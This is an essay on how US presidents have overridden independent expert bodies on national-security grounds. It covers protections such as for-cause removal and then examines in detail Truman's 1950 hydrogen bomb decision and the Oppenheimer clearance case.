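# When presidents override independent expert bodies on national-security grounds

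## How expert bodies are protected, and five ways a president can get past them

In the United States, an expert body is a board, committee or commission that brings specialist judgement to government decisions. Congress, presidents and agencies all create them. Some only give advice, while others license nuclear reactors, set interest rates or write rules that bind private companies. Several have controlled or advised on technology that could do great harm. An override is any act in which a president cites defence, intelligence or an emergency to get a result that such a body opposed, or that the law left to it. Presidents have done this more than once. The best-known case dates from January 1950, when President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb against the advice of the government's own panel of nuclear scientists. Disputes in 2025 and 2026 have concerned reactor safety, surveillance,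 power plants and the review of the most capable AI models.

### Why Congress sets them up

Congress usually gives a task to a department whose head the president may dismiss at any time. Since creating the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railways, it has sometimes chosen a multi-member board with some independence from the White House instead. *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives two reasons for that choice. Congress wanted to keep presidents from directing work that resembles a legislature's or a court's, such as writing rules and judging individual cases. It also assumed that specialists would make better policy with less political influence. Rebecca Slaughter, whom President Trump dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, made the second point in an interview quoted by the Texas Standard, saying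 that independence lets a board decide "on the merits, about the facts".

Advisory committees serve a simpler purpose, which is to tell the government what people outside it know. They are also far more numerous. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 committees under the act, the main statute governing them, in the 2023 fiscal year. Congress had required 58 per cent of them by law, and presidents had ordered only 3 per cent.

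### Advisory committees and independent commissions

An advisory committee can make recommendations but has no legal power to decide. An independent commission has several members and the legal power to make rules, issue licenses or enforce the law. Congress designs it to be partly free of presidential control. The nuclear field has an example of each.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members took over the wartime bomb project, and a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians "to advise the Commission on scientific and technical matters". The commissioners did not have to ask for the committee's advice or follow it. In 1952 the nine scientists then on the committee, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, described their work in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952). The report pointed out that Congress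 had not specified how the committee should get its information or choose the issues it took up. Both therefore depended a good deal on the commissioners' willingness to share information.

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and transferred the old agency's licensing and regulatory work to the new one. A comparison of the two founding texts shows that the new commission's design, set out in the U.S. Code under *Establishment and transfers*, is much sturdier.

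| | General Advisory Committee (1946) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1974) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Advice to the Atomic Energy Commission | Licensing and regulation, by majority vote |
| Members | Nine, the president's choice alone | Five, with the Senate's consent |
| Terms | Six years, staggered | Five years, staggered |
| Party limit | None | At most three members from one party |
| Grounds for dismissal | No rule | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
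| Quorum | No rule | Three |
| Information | No rule | Full access to everything relevant to a member's duties |

The president keeps some influence even here. He picks the chairman, who runs the staff and the budget, and can demote the chairman to ordinary member at any time.

Many advisory committees now work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress passed in 1972 after complaints that committees had multiplied and that nobody could see what they did. Under the Act, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner describe it, federal officials make the final decision on anything a committee recommends. Membership must be fairly balanced in its points of view. Committees must give notice of meetings, open them to the public unless a listed exemption applies, keep minutes, and deposit any report with the Library of Congress. Each committee also needs a charter, which the government must renew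 every two years, and a federal officer has to call each meeting, approve its agenda and attend. The agency that receives the advice therefore has a lot of control over when the committee meets and what it discusses. The Act requires a response only to recommendations from a president's own advisory committees. When one of these committees publishes recommendations, the president must tell Congress what he proposes to do about them or why he will do nothing.

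### The usual protections

Congress has a fairly small stock of devices for protecting an expert body, and combines them differently from one to the next.

- A fixed term sets how long a member normally serves, though by itself it does not stop a president from dismissing the member sooner.
- For-cause protection is a statutory rule that the president may dismiss a member only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance, and so not for a disagreement over policy.
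- Partisan balance caps the number of seats that one party may hold.
- Senate confirmation gives senators a say over who joins, and the power to leave a seat empty.
- A statutory duty to consult obliges officials to hear a body before they act.
- Published advice lets outsiders see when an official has rejected it.

The 1946 Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to consult the Military Liaison Committee, a panel from the War and Navy Departments, on anything the panel considered relevant to military uses, and to keep it fully informed. If the panel objected to what the Commission was doing, the Secretary of War or of the Navy could take the matter to the president for a final decision. The scientists on the General Advisory Committee had no such right of appeal.

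A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part before a body can act. It keeps one or two members from deciding alone, but it also means that vacancies can stop the body from acting. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, generally needs three of its five members before it can approve a utility merger or a gas pipeline, or adopt a new rule, according to E&E News in *Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC’s political independence*.

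For-cause protection has been the main safeguard, at least in combination with fixed terms. The Congressional Research Service found 33 executive-branch boards with full-time members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Of those, 16 had a for-cause clause in their statutes, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Reserve. It cautioned that a member may still follow the president's wishes for political reasons, which no clause can prevent. The clauses are now in doubt because the Supreme Court struck down the Federal Trade Commission's in June 2026, though it spared the Federal Reserve's. FindLaw reported that Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies whose independence the ruling threatens.

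### Five forms of override

A president who wants a different result from the one an expert body would give has five ways to get it.

- Overruling means deciding against the body's advice, as Truman did on the hydrogen bomb.
- Bypassing means moving the decision to another agency or another statute, so that the body has no say. In 2025 the energy secretary used emergency powers to keep open power plants whose owners had planned to close them, with no prior decision by the regulators who normally oversee such closures.
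- Shutting out means denying the body or its members the information or clearance they need. In December 1953 President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer, by then a former chairman of the General Advisory Committee, from atomic secrets.
- Removal means dismissing members before their terms end. Trump dismissed Slaughter and her fellow Democrat Alvaro Bedoya in March 2025, citing his administration's priorities and none of the causes in the statute.
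- Abolition means closing the body or leaving it without members. President Nixon did away with the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973.

Overruling an advisory committee is lawful and ordinary. Congress asked the committee to advise the president, and it has done so even if he rejects the advice. If he had to accept it, the committee would be making the decision. A record of rejected advice may show bad judgement, but it is not evidence of lawbreaking.

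An independent commission is different because Congress has given it the power to decide. A president who expects a decision he dislikes needs separate legal authority to impose his own, and the lawsuit is often about whether he has it. Sometimes Congress itself has authorized him to go around the commissioners. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and he could direct it to hand weapons to the armed forces or to let them make their own.

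Whether a president can freely remove a body's members depends on whether the Constitution lets Congress restrict removal. For commissions like Slaughter's, it was understood to do so for ninety years, until 2026. Abolition depends on who created the body. A president can end a committee that exists only by his own order, but Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that no executive order can terminate one that Congress established by statute. However, a statutory committee cannot do business without a current charter, and a commission cannot vote without a quorum, so a president can stop their work by not renewing the charter or not filling vacancies, even though the bodies still exist in law.

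### What a national-security claim changes

A national-security claim is the executive's assertion that defence, intelligence or an emergency requires the decision it wants, often based on classified evidence that others are not allowed to see. Officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret according to how much damage its release could do, mostly under rules that presidents set by executive order. To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, which the executive grants after a background investigation, and must also need the particular information for their work.

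Congress wrote stricter rules for atomic secrets into law. The 1946 Act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons or producing the material for them, except what the Commission decided it could safely publish. Data that fit this definition was secret even if nobody had stamped the document. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to report on a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before the Commission could hire them or a contractor could give them access to restricted data. The maximum penalty for passing on the data with intent to injure the United States was death.

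When a president brings national security into an ordinary disagreement with a board, the stakes rise for its members. Someone who would readily hold out over the cost of a reactor may not want to be held responsible for a lost war. The board also has less time, because threats are usually presented as urgent. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, for instance, normally requires fifteen days' notice of a meeting, but lets the president shorten that for reasons of national security if he publishes them first.

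Fewer people can also check a national-security claim. Committees may close meetings at which they discuss classified matters. Members without clearance cannot test the claim, and members with clearance cannot explain in public why they doubt it. The officials who make the claim usually also control who may see the evidence, so it is hard for outsiders to tell a well-founded claim from a weak one.

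Judges rarely correct for this. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a security clearance decision. The Court said that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and security affairs unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise.

### Who should have the last word

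The president has a strong case for control over expert bodies. Voters choose him and can punish him, which they cannot do to a commissioner. He commands the armed forces and will take the blame for an attack. Every intelligence agency reports to him, so he may know something that a panel of physicists or reactor engineers does not. Chief Justice Roberts made the constitutional version of this argument in his majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The framers knew executive councils from the states and the Continental Congress, and George Washington had complained that such bodies were slow and could not keep secrets. Alexander Hamilton wanted one person in charge for "activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and because a group makes it hard to tell whom to blame. Roberts quoted another delegate, Charles Pinckney, who expected an able council to thwart a president and a weak one to give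 him something to hide behind. Roberts also made the more practical objection that an agency that escapes the president's supervision often becomes more obedient to Congress.

Slaughter's case was about a trade regulator, not a secret weapons program. But the reasons Roberts took from Hamilton, above all secrecy and speed, apply more strongly to weapons than to consumer protection.

The first argument for an expert body is that a president cannot judge whether a bomb design will work or a reactor vessel will crack, and needs someone who can. The second is continuity. Reactors run for decades, while presidents serve eight years at most, and staggered terms keep some experienced members in place when a new president takes office. The third argument, which I think is the hardest to answer, is about bad news.

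An adviser who can lose a post over an unwelcome finding has a reason to soften it, and the president then gets worse information without knowing it. Congress may also have given commissions broad powers only because it did not expect presidents to control them. Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority in Slaughter's case, and the three dissenters all suggested this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

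Defenders of expertise sometimes overlook its limits. Engineers can estimate the chance that a reactor will fail, but they have no special standing on how much risk the country should accept to stay ahead of a rival. On that question, the president's election counts for more than their training. Many fights between presidents and expert bodies are partly about which of these two questions is being decided.

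The argument from accountability also has a gap. Hamilton thought a single executive was safer because public opinion would restrain him and his misconduct would be easier to discover. Both safeguards depend on the public having information. When the evidence for a decision is secret, voters cannot tell a sound override from a reckless one, so elections constrain a president least when he has the strongest case for acting alone. Members of an expert body who hold clearances may then be among the few people outside his chain of command who can check him, provided they keep their seats and their access.

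## The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949 to 1950

In the autumn of 1949 the members of the General Advisory Committee still held their seats and had access to the atomic secrets relevant to the largest weapons question of the time, whether to build a hydrogen bomb. They advised against it. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The government declassified nearly all of the committee's report in 1974 and has published many of the letters that followed it, so the path from the advice to the order is unusually easy to trace.

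### The Soviet test and the campaign for the Super

The first atomic bombs released their energy by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the Super, also uses fusion, in which light atoms join together. Its designers planned to burn deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is plentiful and cheap, and to ignite it with a fission bomb. Because they could keep adding deuterium, they saw no upper limit to the size of the explosion.

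American physicists had been working on the hydrogen bomb since 1942. *In Any Light*, by the historians Galison and Bernstein (1989), shows that their opinions of it shifted with world politics. In September 1945 a panel of four leading physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Arthur Compton, advised the government against pursuing it. Compton wrote that they would rather lose a war than win it through the human disaster the bomb would cause. From 1947, after talks on international control of atomic energy had failed, the General Advisory Committee supported research at a slow pace. Edward Teller, the physicist who most wanted the bomb, later counted three senior people who worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of about eleven months.

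The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American plane picked up the debris over the North Pacific, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. Physicists had predicted a Soviet bomb at about this time, but most of Washington was shocked. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote a memorandum asking his colleagues for a "quantum jump" in work on the hydrogen bomb, with an effort comparable, if necessary, to the wartime bomb project. He took the memorandum to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Commission for Congress. He also sent it to the staff of the National Security Council, who passed it to Truman a few days later. The president received this case for a crash programme well before the General Advisory Committee met to consider one.

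Two Berkeley physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, saw McMahon on 10 October. They told him that the Soviet Union was giving the Super top priority and might be ahead, and that for the first time they feared losing a war. According to a note in the Joint Committee's files, they based this on the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza's expertise in light elements, and on the argument that a country behind in ordinary atomic bombs had every reason to jump to the next kind. This was a reasonable guess about Soviet incentives, but they offered no evidence of an actual programme. A week later McMahon wrote to the Commission that there was "reason to fear" such a programme.

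### What the committee advised

On 21 October the Commission put questions to the committee that went far beyond physics. It asked whether the government should concentrate on fission bombs or pursue a weapon that would compete with them for the same reactor output, whether the United States would use a Super if it had one, and whether a Super would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs.

Eight of the nine members met in Washington at the end of October, with Oppenheimer as chairman. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of developing the weapon but could not conclude that the country should hold back. The members heard from George Kennan, the State Department's expert on the Soviet Union, and from General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought the weapon's chief value would be "psychological".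 They also heard from two physicists, Hans Bethe, who stressed the technical problems of the Super, and Robert Serber, who argued for a large reactor that Lawrence wanted to build and was glad he did not have to discuss the bomb. Alvarez was not invited, but he stood at the entrance and watched people come and go.

On Saturday afternoon the members still disagreed. James Conant, the president of Harvard, opposed the weapon outright on moral grounds. Fermi thought the country had to explore it and could decide later whether to use it, and Isidor Rabi expected the government to go ahead whatever the committee said. By Sunday both had moved towards Conant's position, and no member was willing to endorse a high-priority programme.

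The General Advisory Committee opposed the hydrogen bomb, but the first of the three parts of its main report (1949) is mostly about building more and better fission weapons. The committee asked the Commission to study new plants for fissionable material, intensify work on tactical bombs, and start a project to produce neutrons, partly for making other bomb materials. It also strongly favoured the "booster", a fission bomb with a little fusion fuel added to raise its power.

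In the second part they described the Super's technical prospects. The design would almost certainly need tritium, a form of hydrogen that is much scarcer than deuterium but burns more easily, to help the fission bomb ignite the main fuel. Calculations could reduce the uncertainty, but only a full test could show whether a given design worked, and finding one that did might take many tests. Still, the members thought success within five years was more likely than not, given "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem". They expected the Super to be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and to cause damage over hundreds of square miles. They could not tell whether it would cost more or less than fission bombs per square mile destroyed.

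In the third part, they all said they hoped the country could avoid developing the weapon and agreed that it would be wrong to commit to an all-out effort "at the present moment". They recommended declassifying enough information for the president to make a public statement of policy. They disagreed about how firm the commitment not to develop the weapon should be, and gave their reasons in two annexes.

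Six members signed the majority annex: Conant, Oppenheimer, the physicists Lee DuBridge and Oliver Buckley, the metallurgist Cyril Smith and the engineer Hartley Rowe. They thought the country should never produce a Super, because the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military gain. Using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and because its power had no natural limit, it "might become a weapon of genocide". They worried that the fallout from a few Supers could have global effects, and that owning the weapon would turn world opinion against the United States. They also addressed the objection that the Russians might build one anyway. An American Super would not deter the Russians from trying, they answered, and if the Russians used theirs, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect from its existing atomic stockpile.

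Fermi and Rabi, who signed the minority annex, used even harsher words, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But their proposal was more flexible. They wanted the president to tell the world that the United States thought it wrong to begin such a programme, and to invite other nations to join it in a pledge not to do so. They did not think the pledge needed inspectors, because a rival would have to test the weapon and other countries could probably detect the test. American aircraft had detected the Soviet atomic test a few weeks earlier. If a country broke its word, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

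Galison and Bernstein find serious gaps in this advice. The majority thought renunciation safe whatever the Soviet Union did. Fermi and Rabi, in the minority, made renunciation conditional, which implied that a Soviet Super would change the American position. They did not explain why it would, though they had just written that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. None of the eight explained why they now opposed a weapon on which they had approved slow research since 1947. The majority gave only two sentences to what would happen if America stopped and the Soviet Union did not, the question a president reading the report would most have wanted answered.

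### The Commission splits

On 9 November the five commissioners sent Truman their own memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, signed by their chairman, David Lilienthal (1949). They agreed on the technical premises. A Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Development would probably take at least three years, and the Soviet Union could probably develop one in about the same time. Ten explosions might pollute the atmosphere dangerously. They thought that by 1956 a Super programme might not let American bombers destroy a much larger area than they could with more fission bombs.

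The commissioners split three to two on whether to develop the bomb. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth recommended against development "at this time". Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted the president to raise international control with Moscow through secret channels, and to go ahead if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Dean objected that a public renunciation would hand the Soviet Union a possible monopoly. Smyth argued for starting with a negative decision and reviewing it early, because it would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Dean and Strauss also wanted to talk first, so on this point the two sides were closer than the vote suggests.

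### The replies

Three letters in favour of the bomb reached Truman's administration within five days. McMahon's letter to Truman (1949), dated 21 November, was by his own account the longest he had ever sent the president. He attacked the moral distinction central to the committee's report. One Super might scorch a thousand square miles, but so could 143 fission bombs, and he could not see why only the Super was immoral. He made the same comparison with the firebombing of Hamburg and Tokyo.

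On 23 November the Joint Chiefs told the secretary of defense that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States to lack it. Bradley, who signed for them, added that the military case "decisively" outweighed any social, psychological or moral objections, and that American restraint would not stop other countries from developing the bomb. Two days later Strauss argued in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that the country had to be as well armed as any possible enemy, and that a "government of atheists" would not give up the bomb on moral grounds. He also complained about the Commission's memorandum. He had wanted it to limit the commissioners' judgement to their areas of competence and include the views of the State and Defense Departments.

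When the committee met again on 2 and 3 December, no member wished to change the advice. DuBridge added a calculation missing from the October report. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area. No realistic target was that large, and McMahon had counted square miles without considering whether they contained anything to destroy. DuBridge thought that about thirty ordinary atomic bombs would do the same job. A Super would use as much fissionable material as four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take reactor time that could produce material for four more. Each Super would therefore mean forgoing eight atomic bombs, before counting anything else it required. DuBridge put its final advantage at two or three to one per unit of area.

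The chiefs replied in more detail on 13 January 1950, in a memorandum on the "military views of members of General Advisory Committee". They estimated that finding out whether the bomb would work would cost 100 to 200 million dollars, which they thought the country could easily afford. They denied intending to destroy large cities for its own sake, and wrote that it was "folly" to argue over whether one weapon was more immoral than another, because the blame for war lay with whoever started it. Truman said their paper "made a lot of sense".

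The subject line suggests that the Defense Department saw part of the report as lay opinion on a military subject. That was partly fair, since physicists have no special knowledge of deterrence, and Smyth told Truman that he was keenly aware of his own lack of competence in the wider question. But the Commission had asked the committee to assess the weapon's military value, and the military had done little analysis of its own. In mid-November Robert LeBaron, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which represented the services at the Commission, admitted that military analysts had not yet thought deeply about how they would use a Super or what it would add to fission bombs. The chiefs also had no more authority than Conant on whether one weapon can be morally worse than another.

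### Who was free to argue

Until November 1949, hardly anyone outside a small circle knew that the government was considering whether to develop a hydrogen bomb. Truman seems not to have known of work on the weapon, then called the Super, before that September. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which often criticised secrecy, chose not to print speculation about the bomb in case it encouraged the Soviet Union. The committee and all five commissioners wanted a public discussion. The commissioners told Truman that discussing the general principles would give away no secrets because they were already widely known. The Joint Chiefs, however, considered everything about the American effort a military secret of the highest classification.

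On 18 November the *Washington Post* carried the story on its front page, after a senator had let it slip on television. In response, Truman forbade government employees and advisory scientists to discuss it in public. The order applied to both sides but restricted opponents more, because nearly all the committee's members opposed the bomb and many influential supporters held no government post. In January the financier Bernard Baruch, several senators and the scientists Arthur Compton and Harold Urey publicly supported the bomb. Eight of the nine men legally charged with advising on it could not reply. Rabi later regretted that the members had gone home after the October meeting while the bomb's supporters lobbied. Galison and Bernstein point out that Oppenheimer lobbied too, and that supporters had no official channel like his.

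After the decision, Truman told Lilienthal that nobody was to release further official information about the bomb without his approval. The Commission then barred its staff and consultants from discussing even the unclassified technical aspects. Lilienthal told the committee about the decision on the afternoon of 31 January, and wrote in his diary that the meeting was "like a funeral party", especially when he said they were all gagged.

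Conant and the rest of the committee believed that they had lost the argument because of secrecy. Opinion polls only partly support this view. In a poll taken just before and after Truman's announcement, 73 per cent favoured his decision and 18 per cent opposed it, so open debate would probably not have led the United States to renounce the bomb. But respondents to the same poll were almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with Moscow first, and by March 68 per cent wanted to try for one before proceeding with the bomb. Most people doubted that talks would succeed. A public argument might have strengthened the case for talking first, which Fermi and Rabi had made in one form and Dean and Strauss in another.

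### The three-man committee and the order

In November 1949 Truman appointed a special committee of the National Security Council to advise him on the Super, made up of Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. It included no one from the General Advisory Committee. Johnson was for the bomb and Lilienthal against it, so the outcome depended on Acheson, whom Truman trusted. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer, a friend from earlier work on arms control, but was not convinced. He asked an associate how anyone could "persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'". Kennan advised him against the weapon, while Paul Nitze, who was taking over Kennan's post, advised him to go ahead. Oppenheimer had planned to appeal to Truman in person but gave up the idea after talking to Acheson.

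The three met on 22 December but did not meet again for more than a month, partly because Acheson and Johnson distrusted each other. Meanwhile, the Commission's majority against the bomb was breaking up. On 27 January Smyth hinted to the Joint Committee that he might now support the bomb, and Pike told the committee that he did not know what his own views were. McMahon warned Truman that at least one Democrat on the committee was threatening to "sound off on the floor" of Congress.

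On the morning of 31 January the three agreed to recommend that the government pursue the Super at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal did so reluctantly. Acheson had wanted to state explicitly that the president was putting off any decision on production, but dropped the sentence when Johnson objected. Johnson had an appointment with Truman at 12.30 and wanted to use it because he felt that pressure in Congress made the matter urgent. Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting.

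In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman wrote that it was "part of my responsibility as Commander in Chief" to see that the country could defend itself. He had directed the Commission "to continue its work" on atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Lilienthal had suggested the reference to continuing, which made the order sound less like a new start. Truman's letter to Lilienthal (1950), in the *President's Secretary's Files*, instructed the Commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible and to settle the scale and pace of the effort jointly with the Defense Department. In a later Defense Department memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Foster recalled that the order also called for the services to develop, at the same time,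 the aircraft and other equipment needed to carry the weapon.

### In what sense this was an override

Truman overruled the General Advisory Committee, which the law clearly allowed him to do. The committee had no vote and no right to appeal to him, but its advice reached him because the commissioners attached it to their memorandum. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 already required his consent for making bombs.

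The Atomic Energy Commission had legal power to decide, and its members told Truman that they had ordinarily taken full responsibility for developing new types of weapon, after consulting the Defense Department. A vote of three to two might have settled the matter for a lesser weapon, but they judged the implications of this one too large and wrote, "We recognize fully that this decision is one for the President." The majority's view therefore became advice. Truman then took his final recommendation from a group in which the Commission held one of the three seats. This came close to bypassing the Commission, though no statute specified whom he had to consult.

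Both camps had access to the same physics, and the committee members understood it better than the men who overruled them. The security claim rested on a prediction about Stalin that neither side could prove. Truman dismissed no one from the committee. Fermi, Rowe and Seaborg left when their terms ended in 1950, and he filled the vacancies. Oppenheimer stayed, but his opposition to the bomb later counted against him when the government revoked his clearance.

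### Whether the committee's advice was safe

The hydrogen bomb design under consideration in January 1950 did not work. Over the following months the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, working with Fermi, calculated that the deuterium would not keep burning. The estimated need for tritium also rose sharply, and Teller had no solution. In November Dean, by then the Commission's chairman, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 atomic bombs.

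The solution came early in 1951, when Teller and Ulam proposed using X-rays from the fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel to a very high density, which made it far easier to burn. The earlier plan had been to heat the fuel. Bethe described the discovery in these terms, but the published accounts are incomplete because the original papers remain secret. Oppenheimer later called the idea "technically sweet" and supported it. The committee's doubts about the old design had been sound, and its estimate of better than even odds within five years was, if anything, cautious.

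The first test, Mike, took place on 1 November 1952 and released 10 megatons, the energy of 10 million tons of TNT. That month the United States also tested King, a pure fission bomb of half a megaton. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb with some fusion fuel on 12 August 1953, but it was probably smaller than King. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Bravo, a 15-megaton superbomb that the Air Force could readily adapt for delivery by plane. The Soviet Union tested its first true superbomb, of a few megatons, in November 1955.

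Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, used these dates to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he accepted the pessimists' main premise, that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and continued its own work. He also assumed that the United States would have followed the rest of the committee's report, including its advice on the booster and better fission bombs. In that case, York argued, the Soviet test of August 1953 would have set off an American crash programme. It would have had more public support than the real one, results from the booster tests, and much better computers, and York expected it to produce a superbomb in about the same time or less.

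| | Actual dates | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Soviet bomb, partly fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

The two alternatives differ in how much the Soviet designers had learned from the Americans. York thought they had learned from Mike that a much better design existed, and that its fallout might well have given them clues to that design. He expected that without Mike they would have taken some years longer. Even in the worse case, the two countries would have tested within a few months of each other. Building a large stockpile after a first test takes several years, and the United States had the greater capacity to produce one.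 In the meantime it would have had King and a large number of ordinary bombs. York also saw some chance, much less than even, that the delay would have let Eisenhower and Khrushchev agree to do without the weapon.

York shows that the disaster Strauss and McMahon feared was unlikely, but he does less to show that waiting would have done any good. Alvarez recalled Oppenheimer telling him in October 1949 that the Soviet Union would not build the bomb if the United States did not, but the evidence is against that prediction. York himself writes that the Soviet government began a high-priority programme at about the same time as Truman did. Andrei Sakharov, one of the chief designers of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin's circle would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness, and pressed on in either case.

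A defender of Truman can add that York wrote with hindsight. In January 1950 nobody knew about the 1951 redesign, or that the Soviet bomb of 1953 would be fairly small. Truman did have the unanimous opinion of his commissioners that the Russians could probably build a Super as fast as the Americans. The chiefs' argument was also partly about fear, which York's comparison of test dates and stockpiles leaves out. A Soviet superbomb in November 1955, with the first American one perhaps still months away, would have frightened Americans and their allies whatever the stockpile figures. The fallout clues are the weakest part of York's more hopeful scenario. If Soviet designers would have found the better design without them, his most probable world becomes his worst one. On his figures that world was still tolerable, but it offered little benefit to offset the alarm.

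### The historians' disagreement

Warner Schilling, a political scientist who interviewed Oppenheimer about the case, subtitled his 1961 article on the decision *How to Decide Without Actually Choosing*. The wording of the order fits that description. Truman approved a feasibility study, left the pace to two agencies and postponed the question of production. He also ordered a review of national objectives in light of a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb, which led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68* that April. The paper that recommended the review raised the question of whether a feasibility programme would prejudge the larger decisions, and the programme very nearly did. On 10 March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to giving atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, Truman secretly approved preparations for production, less than six weeks after his first order and while scientists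 still did not know whether the bomb would work.

*Super Bomb*, a later book by Schilling and Ken Young, focuses on conflict between organisations. Galison and Bernstein give more weight to the scientists, who kept the idea alive through the 1940s and brought it to the politicians. In their account, neither the weapons laboratories nor the armed forces lobbied very hard before January 1950. They do not think the scientists on either side swayed Truman in the end, and they call his decision "virtually inevitable", given his own leanings, his worries about Congress and the public, and his respect for Acheson. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, took the opposing view in *The Missed Chance to Stop the H-Bomb* (1982).

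From the documents, it is hard to imagine Truman renouncing the bomb for good, as six members of the committee wanted, but easier to imagine him delaying it for some months to approach Moscow. Fermi and Rabi had proposed a pledge that other countries could check from outside, and Dean and Strauss, who both favoured the bomb, had proposed secret talks before going ahead. Yet on 31 January the three-man committee recommended starting at once. Late in 1952, opponents of the bomb tried again to postpone the Mike test and seek a testing ban with the Soviet Union, but failed.

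## Oppenheimer's security clearance, 1953 to 1954

Oppenheimer's term on the General Advisory Committee ended in 1952, but the Atomic Energy Commission kept him on as a consultant and he kept his clearance for atomic secrets. The clearance mattered more than the committee post because he advised several departments on secret work and needed it for all of them. When the Eisenhower administration took it away, he lost his influence on weapons policy in all those departments, even though he no longer had a committee seat to be dismissed from.

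### Borden's letter

William Borden was executive director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy from 1949 until June 1953. Commissioner Campbell, voting on the case, recalled that Borden had access in that post to the Commission's files and the FBI's reports on Oppenheimer (*Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, 1954). The National Park Service's *People of the AEC* says Borden advocated a larger atomic stockpile and influenced Senator McMahon to support the hydrogen bomb. He left the committee after changes in Congress and an incident with secret documents.

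On 7 November 1953, William Borden wrote to J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, that in his opinion Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent (Borden 1953, *William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer*). He also stressed Oppenheimer's influence, counting more than 35 important government committees, panels and projects in which Oppenheimer had taken part. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* lists some of Borden's reasons: long-standing Communist associations, donations to Communist causes, false statements to security officers and "his stand on the H-bomb".

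Most of this was old. The Commission had reviewed the FBI's file in 1947, when Strauss was already a member, and had let Oppenheimer keep his clearance. Eisenhower noted in his diary that the letter contained little new evidence, but on 3 December he ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information until officials had looked into the matter. One reason for caution was that Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for Communists in government and would have attacked a president who ignored such a letter. Another was Eisenhower's own executive order of April 1953, which had tightened the rules so that officials could clear a person only if doing so was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security".

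Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, told Oppenheimer on 21 December that he could resign his consultancy quietly. Oppenheimer answered that resigning would mean agreeing that he was unfit to serve, and asked for a hearing.

### The hearing and the two votes

Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager, signed the letter of charges on 23 December. Nearly all of it concerned Oppenheimer's left-wing friends and donations before and during the war. The text in Famous Trials' *Letter Outlining Charges Against Robert Oppenheimer* (1953) even includes a 1941 house-warming party with an admission charge for the benefit of *The People's World*, a Communist newspaper. The last charge concerned his advice on the hydrogen bomb. Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb in 1949, continued to oppose it after Truman's order, and helped to slow the work by discouraging other scientists.

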